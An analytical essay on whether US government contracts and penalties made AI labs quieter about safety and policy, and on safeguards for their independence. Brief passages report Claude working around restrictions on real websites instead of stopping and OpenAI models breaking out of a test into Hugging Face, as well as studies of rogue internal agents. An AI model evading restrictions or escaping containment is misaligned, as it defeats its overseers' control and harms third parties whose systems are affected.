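Of the four labs that Stanford scored in both years, Meta lost the most points, although it had no July award. If Pentagon money made labs secretive, one would expect the labs with awards to have generally lost more. But this is weak evidence, because Stanford made several of its criteria stricter in 2025, and many of them concern matters such as training data, which officials have little reason to hide. The average for all companies fell from 58 to 41, partly because four low-scoring companies joined the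 index. Without them, it would have been about 50.

A lab can earn credit toward the institute's information-sharing grade by publishing the instructions it gives its models, but also by supporting safety laws, answering the institute's survey and endorsing the institute's own statement on superintelligence.

xAI did badly on both measures and did not answer the institute's 2026 survey. It also went to court against a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google complied, according to AlgeriaTech's *The Most Capable Models Are Now the Most Opaque*. xAI might have become more secretive as it grew closer to Washington, but it has no earlier Stanford score, and its grade from the institute was already poor.

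These scores measure how much a lab discloses, not how awkward the disclosures are. Risk reports, in which a lab argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, are more revealing. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed a pilot report from Anthropic in October 2025. Anthropic produced further reports in February and August 2026, so it kept publishing them after both the Pentagon award and the blacklisting.

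Some of this material was embarrassing. In May 2026, METR (2026) publicly concluded that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion. The August report disclosed that Anthropic had run 133 million contractor conversations with its bioweapon filters off, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic had also run an unusual, though hardly independent, check on the draft by giving a Claude model access to internal messages and asking it whether the draft left out or redacted too much.

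On 9 October 2026 Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Anthropic was still fighting the Pentagon in court, and the Commerce Department could still bring back the export controls, so a lab that wanted above all to avoid annoying Washington would have had good reason not to publish.

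Outsiders could have discovered some of these incidents anyway, because the agencies controlled the websites. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test. A committee letter published by the House of Commons (2026) identifies the victim as Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and could have revealed the break-in itself. Both disclosures are decent evidence against a complete chilling effect, but weaker evidence about whether labs would disclose faults that only they can see and that would embarrass the government more than the lab.

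### What Anthropic redacted

METR's reviews also record what labs removed before publication, which is unusually direct evidence of suppression. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study of the risk that AI agents inside the labs might go rogue. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* stated that the labs had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text.

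Anthropic later treated two reviews of its August risk report differently. It had the right to veto the first, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), but removed nothing. The second came with a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the information could help other developers move faster.

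Public documents could also give a more reassuring impression than private ones. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic's public August report put the acceleration at "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version added that a true figure above 2 was plausible, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk had been low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

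The redactions were most likely made for commercial reasons. A rival could learn from details of how Anthropic speeds up its research, and there is no sign that the details would embarrass officials. But a lab could give the same reason for hiding details that would embarrass them, and a legislature that cannot see the material has to take that reason on trust. When a British parliamentary committee asked for the full report, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, White (2026), refused and accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard to verify. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy.

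In September 2026, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to the UK AI Security Institute, according to *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026). Government pressure is a more plausible explanation in this case. That month, the White House reportedly wanted to review new models before British testers saw them, so Anthropic may have been avoiding trouble with Washington. It may also have been short of time before a launch, or unwilling to face another critical examination. The timing alone is not enough to establish the reason.

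### Permitting military use

The Future of Life Institute lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta among the companies that once banned military applications and later reversed course.

| Lab | Earlier limit | Change | Position in mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Its usage policy forbade "military and warfare" uses | Removed those words in January 2024, but kept a separate ban on using its tools to develop or use weapons | Sells to the Pentagon for classified work and relies on its filters, cloud deployment and contract wording as safeguards |
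| Meta | Llama's terms barred military, warfare and espionage uses | Made an exception in November 2024 for the US government, its contractors and four close allies, and added more allies in September 2025 | Governments must use its models ethically and follow international law |
| Google | Its 2018 principles ruled out weapons and some surveillance | Removed the list of applications it would not pursue in February 2025 | Opposes domestic mass surveillance, and autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but has not publicly sought firm guarantees |
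| Anthropic | A general ban on military use | Made exceptions for government customers, which it last updated in March 2026 | Forbids mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons |
| xAI | No earlier ban on record | Launched a government business in July 2025 | Stresses what its models can do for soldiers, not limits on their use |

OpenAI and Meta changed their policies before Donald Trump returned to office, so fear of his administration cannot explain either decision. OpenAI made its change a year before his inauguration and 17 months before its first large Pentagon contract, while Meta made its change the day before the election.

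Google's timing looks more suspicious because it removed its weapons pledge 15 days after the inauguration and five months before its Pentagon award. In a blog post, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, explained the change by citing a "complex geopolitical landscape" and arguing that democracies should lead in AI. But Google had won a place on a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract in December 2022, while the pledge was still in force. A company that large had probably also begun discussing such a change before January.

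OpenAI loosened its policy well before it won a large Pentagon contract, which suggests that it wanted new sales rather than feared losing existing ones. Google's motives are harder to separate, because it had the cloud contract to protect as well as new work to win. Meta gained less directly, when its partner Anduril, a defence company, later won a $159 million army contract to develop battlefield glasses with Meta. None of these changes looks like patronage, because the government wanted services that the old policies had forbidden, and there is no sign that it asked for political support.

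A lab that voluntarily drops a restriction has not lost its independence in the sense used here, because dropping it does not show that the lab would be unable to refuse. But the restriction may be hard to restore. Anthropic could at least argue that it had never sold Claude to the Pentagon for the two disputed uses. A lab that withdrew permission after allowing a use for years would have a weaker case, and the agency might depend on the model by then.

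The labs also responded to Anthropic's punishment in different ways. OpenAI added its wording on domestic surveillance three days after the president's order against Anthropic, following a public backlash against its own deal. This suggests that the punishment didn't simply frighten rivals, but the Pentagon agreed to the change, so OpenAI may have risked little by asking for more protection. Google's classified contract, signed in April, appears to have weaker limits. Anthropic wrote its two restrictions into its published policy on 16 March, within two weeks of the formal designation.

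A lab that cannot see how a customer uses its model has little chance to refuse a use that its contract prohibits. After an American strike on a school in Iran reportedly killed around 120 children, journalists asked Amodei whether Claude had played a part. He conceded that he did not know how the military had used it, but maintained that the use did not cross Anthropic's red lines because a human had made the final decision.

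### Criticising policy

In early 2025, the new administration asked for comments on a national AI Action Plan. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes OpenAI's March submission, which warned of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030", and Google's, which described a global competition whose outcome policy decisions would determine. Abiri argues that companies and officials use this rivalry to justify dismantling safety rules, and that those rules would improve security.

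Both submissions pleased an administration that wanted fewer rules, but the two companies had wanted much the same before it took office. OpenAI lobbied to weaken parts of the European Union's AI Act in 2023. In 2024 both companies opposed California's SB 1047, which would have required outside safety evaluations. Sam Altman's position seems to have changed more. In 2023 he urged the Senate to introduce federal licensing, but in 2025 he told legislators that requiring government approval would be "disastrous". OpenAI's lobbying in Europe suggests that the company already disliked strict rules when he called for licensing, though the change might still be deference to a new president.

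Anthropic is the better test because it had more disagreements with the administration. In October 2025, Amodei published *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025) in response to what he considered a wave of inaccurate claims about the company. In it, he strongly agreed with Vice President JD Vance, listed Anthropic's federal contracts, praised the Action Plan and mentioned the former Trump officials on the company's advisory council. He also denied that Claude was unusually biased, three months after the president's order on "woke AI".

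But his positions had hardly changed. He defended Anthropic's opposition to a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove from the president's budget bill, and its support for SB 53, a California law that requires large labs to publish their safety protocols. He also objected to selling advanced chips to China, and cited two Republican senators who agreed. The statement suggests that political pressure affected how Anthropic presented its disagreements more than whether it voiced them. Four months later, Amodei publicly refused the Pentagon's terms.

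Positions on state laws are easier to compare across labs:

| Lab | SB 1047, California, 2024 | Federal limits on state laws, 2025 | SB 53, California, 2025 | SB 315, Illinois, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Raised concerns, then gave cautious support | Opposed | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| OpenAI | Opposed | Supported | No public position | Endorsed |
| Google | Opposed | Called for federal leadership | An industry group that represents it opposed the bill | A trade group it belongs to opposed the bill |
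| Meta | Opposed | Supported | No public position | A trade group it belongs to opposed the bill |
| xAI | Elon Musk supported it | No public position | No public position | No public position |

OpenAI's record is evidence against a simple chilling effect. The company became more supportive of state safety laws while its government business was growing, and it had endorsed the Illinois bill by early June 2026, after officials punished Anthropic. Its support may have been tactical. OpenAI still wanted a common baseline among the states, and a few similar state laws might give it something close to the single national standard it had asked for.

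Google and Meta already disliked state regulation, so they had little criticism of the administration to withdraw. They often spoke through trade groups, which makes it hard to know how strongly either company objects.

xAI fits the chilling hypothesis best at first sight. Musk backed a strict state bill in 2024, and the institute found no public position from his company on the later ones, which came as it was becoming a federal supplier. But xAI sued over state laws in California and Colorado, so it was not silent about state regulation. It seems to have turned against such regulation, and it had a commercial reason to do so.

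The institute also cites a Reuters report that Beijing told DeepSeek not to engage with the media without approval. If DeepSeek then stopped giving interviews, that instruction would be a likely cause even without statistical evidence. The evidence about the American labs contains no instruction as explicit.

### Anthropic's draft bill

On 10 June 2026, Anthropic urged Congress not to block state AI laws unless it passed a rigorous federal one, Sunil (2026) reported in *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations*. Two days later, the Commerce Department's order shut down Fable 5. By October, Anthropic was circulating a draft federal bill that would override some state laws, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), a summary of a Politico story.

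The draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report such risks to the department within 72 hours. Labs could pay the evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results.

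Anthropic's leaked draft of an AI safety bill angered safety advocates. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) argued that the bill was weaker than a rival proposal in Congress and that Anthropic had put its business interests ahead of safety. Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, answered that the draft left out some things Anthropic would like to see in law. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) quoted him and replied that legislators would treat any draft as what the company was asking for. Within days Anthropic said it would revise the bill, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

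The bill would have limited the kind of power that officials had just used against Anthropic. This seriously weakens the interpretation that a punished lab was becoming more compliant, since a company trying to please officials would be unlikely to start by limiting their power. The limits would protect Anthropic's sales as well as its freedom to speak, so the draft does not show which of the two it cared about more. Overriding some state laws was also consistent with its June statement, provided that the federal law was rigorous, but the critics' main complaint was that it was not.

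Anthropic also kept taking positions that differed from its rivals'. In September it disagreed with Google and OpenAI over a Massachusetts proposal to make large developers hire independent evaluators every four months, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*. White's letter to the British committee notes that Amodei called that month for companies to "pace the frontier" and in December proposed a legal speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves.

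### Interviews, hearings and staff letters

Most research that asks people about labs and governments studies how labs influence governments, rather than the reverse. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 17 experts on American AI policy. Fifteen described companies setting the agenda, 13 described advocacy, ten described influence over academics, and nine described companies managing the information that reaches policymakers. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) cites the 2024 paper alongside older research on business influence over regulators.

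The interviewers asked how industry captures policy, so if few of the experts mentioned officials intimidating labs, that would be almost no evidence that it does not happen. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, by Birhane and colleagues, has the same limitation because it maps how the industry interferes with regulation and how governments go along with it.

*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) is a coded study of six Senate hearings on AI from 2023 and 2024. It looks for assumptions about technology that dominated the hearings and suited the industry. A single researcher who sets out to find industry influence may well see more of it than others would. But the hearings predate the 2025 Pentagon awards, so they could serve as a baseline for checking whether criticism of the government became rarer in the same labs' later testimony.

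This research also suggests another reason labs and officials agree. If OpenAI helped persuade officials that competition with China should decide AI policy, later agreement between them would be evidence of the lab's influence rather than its fear.

In September 2026 Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee, asked ministers why Matt Clifford could take a global lobbying job at Anthropic while chairing ARIA, a public agency that funds research. Her letter, which the House of Commons published, concerns the risk that ARIA might favour Anthropic. The appointment could also influence Anthropic, which might hesitate to embarrass a government that its lobbyist depends on for his public post.

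Letters from staff bear more directly on the question. In April 2026 about 600 Google employees, many of them at DeepMind, asked chief executive Sundar Pichai not to deepen the company's AI work with the Pentagon, but Google went ahead. More than 4,000 had signed the petition against Project Maven in 2018, so open dissent may have become rarer. Google dismissed more than 50 employees in 2024 after protests over a cloud contract with the Israeli government, and some colleagues may have decided that signing was too risky. Others may have come to support defence work, or the critics may already have left.

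If fear did keep people from signing, their employer was the more immediate cause. The institute's reviewers similarly criticised Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which bars a person from criticising the company. A government may not need to threaten researchers if managers who want its contracts already discourage them from speaking out.

In the institute's 2026 survey, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta said their whistleblowing policies cover pressure to suppress safety concerns. The number of complaints about such pressure, and how many involved a government customer, would be much better evidence than the number of signatures on a letter.

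### Other reasons to change

Competition probably explains more of the labs' secrecy than politics does. Anthropic gave competition as the reason for its redactions. The institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause development unilaterally if their models approached dangerous limits, and that some had made pausing depend on what competitors did. A lab under this pressure would hide its research methods and move faster even if no official had any power over it.

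In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic's preparations to sell shares also make its disclosures and silences harder to interpret. Securities lawyers usually advise such a company to limit its executives' public comments, but also to disclose known problems before investors can sue over them. The report on real websites appeared 17 days before Anthropic's public filing, so it might reflect legal caution as much as frankness. Legal caution could also explain an unusually quiet month.

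Litigation can have similar effects. Anthropic was suing the government, so its lawyers had reason to check anything it said about the Pentagon. OpenAI and Google faced lawsuits from families who blamed chatbots for relatives' suicides, which gave both companies a strong motive not to describe their models' faults in writing, whatever the government thought. Disclosure laws have the opposite effect. All five labs published or expanded their safety frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, and some of that disclosure may have been required by law.

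The labs may also have changed their minds about military work. Mistral, a French lab that depends much less on Washington, has also embraced defence work, which brings in 10 to 15 per cent of its revenue. It has contracts or partnerships with the armed forces of France, Singapore and Luxembourg. American political favour cannot easily explain that, so part of the shift among American labs probably has a wider cause, such as war in Europe or the money available for defence. But Mistral also has government customers to please, so its example does not show whether labs sincerely changed their minds or wanted public contracts.

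## What has protected independence

A safeguard can protect an organisation's independence by taking a decision away from officials, or by reducing how much the organisation would lose if they decided against it. Courts can undo a penalty, as one in San Francisco did for Anthropic, but only after officials have imposed it. Other safeguards work before that point, though most block only one or two of the ways officials can put pressure on an organisation.

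### Rules for publicly funded research

The US government supports 41 research centres run by contractors, including Livermore and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. Federally funded research at these centres came to over $31 billion in the 2024 financial year (Gallo, 2026, *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*). The centres have access to government secrets and companies' confidential data. In return, the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers* requires them to act "with objectivity and independence" and to avoid conflicts of interest. They may not use this access to compete with private companies.

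These rules protect a centre's advice from commercial pressure much better than from pressure by the agency that pays for it. A centre must disclose its affairs fully to its sponsor, but the rules give it no matching right to disclose anything to the public. Under criteria from 1967, at least 70 per cent of a centre's money had to come from the federal government, typically from one agency. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Part 35—Research and Development Contracting* (2025) kept both the duty of independence and the sponsor's power when officials rewrote the rules. At least every five years, the head of the agency that receives the centre's advice decides whether to continue the sponsorship, after a review that considers how well the centre has maintained its independence.

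The rules give a centre some protection against suddenly losing its sponsor. A sponsor that wants to leave must tell the other agencies that use the centre and let them take over sponsorship, much as the nuclear agency took over JASON's. Contracts can also last for decades. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory has worked under the same one since 1964.

None of this helped the Institute for Defense Analyses in 2025. It supplied analysts to the Pentagon's weapons-testing office, which Congress had created in 1983 because it did not trust the military's own accounts of how well weapons worked. CBS News' *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank* reported that Hegseth cut the office's civilian staff from 118 to 30 and ended all its contractor support, including all of the institute's work for it. He called much of the work redundant and expected to save over $300 million a year. This was probably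 not retaliation, since there is no sign that he was punishing a particular finding. But an official who did want to punish one could have used the same power and given the same reason.

One drawback of these centres for the public is weaker competition. Gallo notes that members of Congress have questioned contracts awarded without bidding and centres that expand beyond their original purpose.

Another American rule protects findings more directly. In the early 1980s, officials used export controls and a 1981 amendment to the Atomic Energy Act to keep dozens of unclassified papers out of conferences that foreigners attended, according to Physics Today. President Reagan settled the matter in September 1985 by issuing the *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*, usually called NSDD-189. It covers federally funded fundamental research, meaning basic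 and applied work that scientists ordinarily publish. If national security requires controlling such research, the agency must classify it. Otherwise, the agency may not restrict what the researchers report unless a statute allows it.

NSDD-189 bars contract and grant conditions that would restrict publication of unclassified results. An agency is supposed to decide whether to classify a project before it awards the money, which offers protection because nobody yet knows whether the results will embarrass anyone. But agencies also review continuing projects, so an official could still classify a result after seeing it. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy* criticised this loophole at the time. The rule has nevertheless lasted for decades, and AAU's *DOD Reaffirms that Fundamental Research Results Should be Unrestricted* reproduces a later memo in which the Defense Department told the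 armed services to respect it.

The directive does not stop officials from choosing whom to fund, so a university that is free to publish every result of a grant can still fear losing the next one. More than a dozen researchers have sued the National Institutes of Health, arguing that the way it screens grants violates the First Amendment (Knott, 2026, *Researchers Accuse NIH of Viewpoint Discrimination in New Class Action Lawsuit*). In October 2026, Peck reported that the Pentagon had told 30 universities to review their foreign ties or risk losing federal money (2026, *Academic institutions sever foreign research ties to comply with Pentagon order*).

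The directive would protect an AI lab even less. It excludes proprietary research, which includes most of what labs learn about unreleased models. Its exception for statutes also allows export controls like those the Commerce Department imposed on Anthropic. Any president can also revoke the directive.

A drawback of NSDD-189 is that rivals can read research funded by American taxpayers. A 1982 study by the National Academy of Sciences found that open publication had contributed little to the Soviet Union's acquisition of American technology. Open publication could do more harm in AI, because anyone who reads how to bypass a model's safeguards may be able to do it the same day.

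### Laws that require labs to publish

An official annoyed by a safety finding can blame the lab for publishing it if the lab did so by choice. But if the law requires every large lab to publish the same kind of finding, the official can infer very little about a lab's loyalty from the fact that it published.

In an earlier example, a lab kept quiet because a 2 per cent risk of losing a $5 billion licence, an expected loss of $100 million, outweighed the $50 million it would gain by publishing a statement. A legal duty to publish, with a $1 million fine for silence, would barely change that calculation. But if the duty led officials to stop treating publication as defiance, and the risk fell to 0.5 per cent, the expected loss would be $25 million and the lab would publish. So the duty works mainly by changing how officials react, and it would fail if they punished labs for disclosures the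 law required.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) places most of its duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and, when they release a new model, summaries of their risk assessments. They may not make materially false statements about these risks. The fine is at most $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. New York's RAISE Act, as amended by the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), copies much of this wording. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

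Both laws define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also have helped someone make a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped control. Many findings that could embarrass a government fall outside this definition:

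| Finding | What California and New York require |
|---|---|
| A new public model could help someone make a biological weapon | A published summary by the time of release |
| A model used only inside the lab poses the same risk | A confidential summary to a state office |
| A model escapes control and injures someone | A confidential report, within 15 days in California or 72 hours in New York |
| A model invents details in intelligence summaries | Nothing |
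| A lawful federal operation that uses the model creates a danger | Nothing |
| A federal AI policy is unwise | Nothing |

Neither law would have helped the lab in the opening example about intelligence summaries. California's law also did not clearly require the two frankest disclosures of 2026, Anthropic's report on real websites and OpenAI's account of its models' breakout. Nobody was reported injured in either case, so the law would have required a report only if a model had deceived its developer, outside a test designed to provoke deception, in a way that materially raised the risk of catastrophe.

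The exclusion for lawful federal activity matters more now that many labs have accepted any-lawful-use terms, because it covers the uses those terms permit. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a lab and a federal agency. An agency could therefore use a confidentiality clause to remove part of a lab's duty to publish, and a lab that preferred to stay silent would have little reason to object.

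Labs may also redact trade secrets and anything that could harm national security. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted version for five years. An official who wanted a finding hidden could suggest that it was sensitive, and the public would struggle to tell whether it was.

Illinois partly addressed this problem with a law, signed on 6 July 2026, that requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audits start in 2028, and neither California nor New York requires them, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that auditors must get unredacted versions of what the lab publishes. The lab pays the auditor, as Boeing paid its authorised representatives,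 but the payment cannot depend on the result and the auditor can have no other financial interest in the lab (McDermott, *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*).

An auditor could notice that a lab had labeled something merely awkward as a national security matter. But the audit tests whether the lab complied with the law, so it will not uncover findings outside the law's scope. The public also gets only a summary and a redacted report, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

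SB 53 also protects employees who assess serious risks. If such an employee shows that the lab punished them partly for a protected report, the lab must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done so anyway. A judge deciding whether to block the punishment temporarily must consider its chilling effect on other staff. The protections cover reports to managers, the attorney general and federal authorities, but not to newspapers, so they would not have covered the public criticism for which Arthur Tamplin lost his staff. New York's law has no whistleblower provisions. SB 53 already requires an anonymous reporting system with monthly updates for the employee, although Davis Wright Tremaine presents Illinois's system as an advance on California.

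These laws are too new for anyone to know whether they will force a lab to publish something that officials wanted hidden. Congress could also override them, although Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) calls the three laws together "essentially a national framework". Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* mentions an executive order by President Trump that aims to limit state regulation of AI. Labs that want relief from state laws have to ask federal politicians for it, and those politicians can ask for something in return.

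The direct cost to the public seems small, since the largest labs already wrote many of these documents voluntarily. A badly judged disclosure could help an attacker, which is the best argument for keeping some reports confidential.

### Rules for government shareholders

Norway's government owns two-thirds of the oil company Equinor and large stakes in several other listed companies. Its ownership policy separates the state's role as a shareholder from its roles as regulator and policymaker. The trade and industry ministry manages the Equinor shares, while other bodies regulate oil production. Ministers and civil servants do not sit on these companies' boards, and the state is supposed to act through the shareholders' meeting, like any other investor.

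The policy has held under political pressure. In 2009 environmental groups wanted Equinor, then called StatoilHydro, to leave Canada's oil sands. The government had enough votes to pass the proposal alone, but declined to support it because it considered the investment a commercial decision for the company. The government has been more willing to intervene over who leads companies. In 2015 the industry minister forced out the chairman of Telenor, a telecommunications company, after losing confidence in what he had told her about a corruption case at an affiliate. An owner may have good reasons to remove a chairman, but doing so may also make other chairmen more wary of displeasing the government.

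Because of this restraint, voters cannot easily use companies they own to pursue goals they care about, such as cutting emissions. The restraint also depends heavily on custom, since a Norwegian government that wanted to interfere would still have the votes to do so.

American officials made similar promises during and after the 2008 financial crisis. The Treasury promised to vote its General Motors shares only on major matters such as the choice of directors, and the Federal Reserve Bank of New York placed control of the insurer AIG in a trust with three independent trustees. These limits did not cover informal pressure from politicians. In 2009 Barney Frank, who chaired the House committee that oversaw the bailouts, called General Motors' chief executive about a parts warehouse that the company planned to close in Massachusetts, Frank's home state. The company agreed to keep it open longer.

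Commerce Secretary Lutnick reportedly made calls on Intel's behalf even though the government had agreed to vote its Intel shares with the board. Limits on voting stop officials from choosing a lab's directors, but not from asking for favours. Government testers also still work for the government, which, as an owner, loses money when a lab admits a fault. Norway's separation of ministries deals with that conflict better than limits on voting do.

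### Open bidding and replaceable models

In an open competition, an agency publishes its criteria and has to judge every bid by them. A losing company can protest to the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, or sue in the Court of Federal Claims. A protest to the office usually suspends the contract for up to 100 days. These rules make it harder to use contracts as a reward or punishment, because officials have to give reasons that an outsider can check.

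The $10 billion cloud contract that Google withdrew from in 2018 later tested this safeguard. The Pentagon chose Microsoft in October 2019. Amazon sued, arguing that President Trump had interfered because he disliked its founder, Jeff Bezos, who owns *The Washington Post*. A judge stopped work in February 2020, but only because the Pentagon had probably misjudged one part of Microsoft's price. The Pentagon's inspector general could not determine whether the White House had influenced the award, because officials would not answer some questions about their communications with the White House. The Pentagon cancelled the contract in July 2021 and gave Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle shares of a new one in December 2022.

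Amazon got another chance without having to prove why it had lost. This is a strength of bid protests, because motives are hard to prove. But the Pentagon waited more than three years for its main cloud contract, and a small lab could not have paid for a dispute that long.

Many AI agreements escape most of this review. OpenAI's 2025 Pentagon award was an "other transaction", a type of prototype agreement that is exempt from most purchasing rules, and the Accountability Office has only limited power to review such awards. The White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026) encourages agencies to use these agreements where appropriate. It also favours contracts that start with several competitors and drop the weaker ones as results come in. Competition on results leaves less room for favouritism than a private negotiation, as long as officials publish the results.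 Bid protests do not cover export licences or planning permits.

A contract can also make coercion less necessary. If an agency can quickly switch to another model, it can respond to a refusal by switching. Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, describe how a military system could do this:

1. Every model delivers its output in a common format, so that the rest of the system does not depend on one supplier.
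2. The military controls which version it uses and can return to an older one.
3. Software that the state owns applies the rules on use and passes important decisions to people.
4. If a supplier withdraws, the system switches to another model or continues in a reduced form.

Shleifer and Vishny's bargaining rule suggests why this might protect a lab's freedom to refuse. In the earlier example, each side would lose 25 from a breakdown if there were no good substitute for the lab, but only 5 if there were one. A lab that is easy to replace has less bargaining power, but both sides lose less by walking away, and officials have less reason to force the lab to stay.

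Wei and Shu argue, without data, for protecting the state's control rather than the lab's independence. Under their design, a lab could still decline to supply a model, but the military would set the limits on the model's use. Experience is mixed on whether having other suppliers protects a lab. Google left Project Maven without formal punishment when other companies could do the work. The Pentagon had three other suppliers under contract when it blacklisted Anthropic, although replacing Claude in classified systems was apparently slow. When a lab is easy to replace, officials have one less practical reason to coerce it, but they may still punish it to deter others.

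The government would have to pay for the common software and test several models instead of one. A system built around a common format might also not use the best features of each model.

### Separate public bodies and several customers

Congress split up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 because officials who promote an industry have a reason to overlook its faults. That year it also made the National Transportation Safety Board fully independent of the Department of Transportation, reasoning that an investigator might have to criticise the department and could not do so properly from inside it.

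The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents, publishes its findings and recommends changes. It has five members, with no more than three from the same party. It does not write aviation rules, award contracts or certify aircraft, so it has little to offer a manufacturer in return for silence. In September 2019, after the two 737 MAX crashes, the board told the FAA that the agency had relied on poor assumptions about how pilots respond to several alarms at once. The FAA would have found it much harder to publish that criticism because it had accepted those assumptions itself.

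The board has two weaknesses: the FAA can reject its advice, and its members depend on the president for their jobs. In May 2025 President Trump dismissed its vice-chairman, Alvin Brown, a Democrat, before his term ended. The board costs around $140 million a year, far less than a grounded fleet would cost.

American AI policy has instead moved toward combining roles in one department. The Commerce Department promotes AI exports, restricts them, holds shares in technology companies and houses the centre that has tested labs' models. A separate investigator could examine an incident like OpenAI's break-out and publish the findings, so that the public would not depend on what the lab or the department chose to reveal. The investigator would not make the lab freer to criticise policy. It would start work only after something had gone wrong, and it would need a legal right to see a lab's records.

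An organisation with several customers has less to lose from any one of them, as both RAND and JASON discovered. For a lab, customers in other countries protect best against a cancelled contract, because they do not answer to the same president. But a broad customer base gives little protection against government measures that affect the customers themselves. Foreign customers gave Anthropic no protection in June 2026, when the export order cut them off along with everyone else. Private customers can also leave if a blacklisting threatens their own government work.

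The public loses little when AI labs sell to a wider range of customers, because the labs want more customers anyway. At a publicly funded research centre, by contrast, outside work can distract staff from the job taxpayers fund.

### Can a trust resist a government?

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the company's directors, and its trustees have no financial stake in the company. Anthropic designed the trust to stop investors from putting profit ahead of the company's mission. Investors influence a company mainly by choosing its directors, so giving trustees that choice removes much of the investors' power.

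Officials rarely need to choose a lab's directors to influence it, because they can cancel a contract or refuse a licence whoever sits on the board. Anthropic's trust therefore directly blocks only one means of influence, the equity stake. If the government bought shares in the company, it could not use them to elect a majority of the board unless Anthropic changed its structure or Congress passed a law like Senator Sanders's proposal.

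A trust may still affect how a board responds to threats. Suppose publishing a finding carries an expected loss of $50 million. Directors who answer to investors might value publication at $20 million and stay silent, while directors chosen for their commitment to safety might value it at $60 million and publish. But officials could threaten a more valuable licence, and if that raised the expected loss to $150 million, both boards would stay silent.

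Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms is weak evidence that its trust helps it resist government pressure. Dario Amodei announced the refusal and had held similar views for years, so he might well have refused without a trust. A better test would be a case where the chief executive wanted to give in and the directors chosen by the trustees stopped him.

In July 2013, after the British government threatened legal action, staff at *The Guardian*, a British newspaper, destroyed computers that held documents leaked by Edward Snowden, an American intelligence contractor, while British intelligence officials watched. The newspaper belongs to the Scott Trust, which protected the editor from any owner who might have wanted to drop the story but could not protect the computers from the government. The newspaper continued to report on the documents from New York, where it had copies. Like the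 *Financial Times* in the Wirecard affair, it benefited from being partly out of one government's reach.

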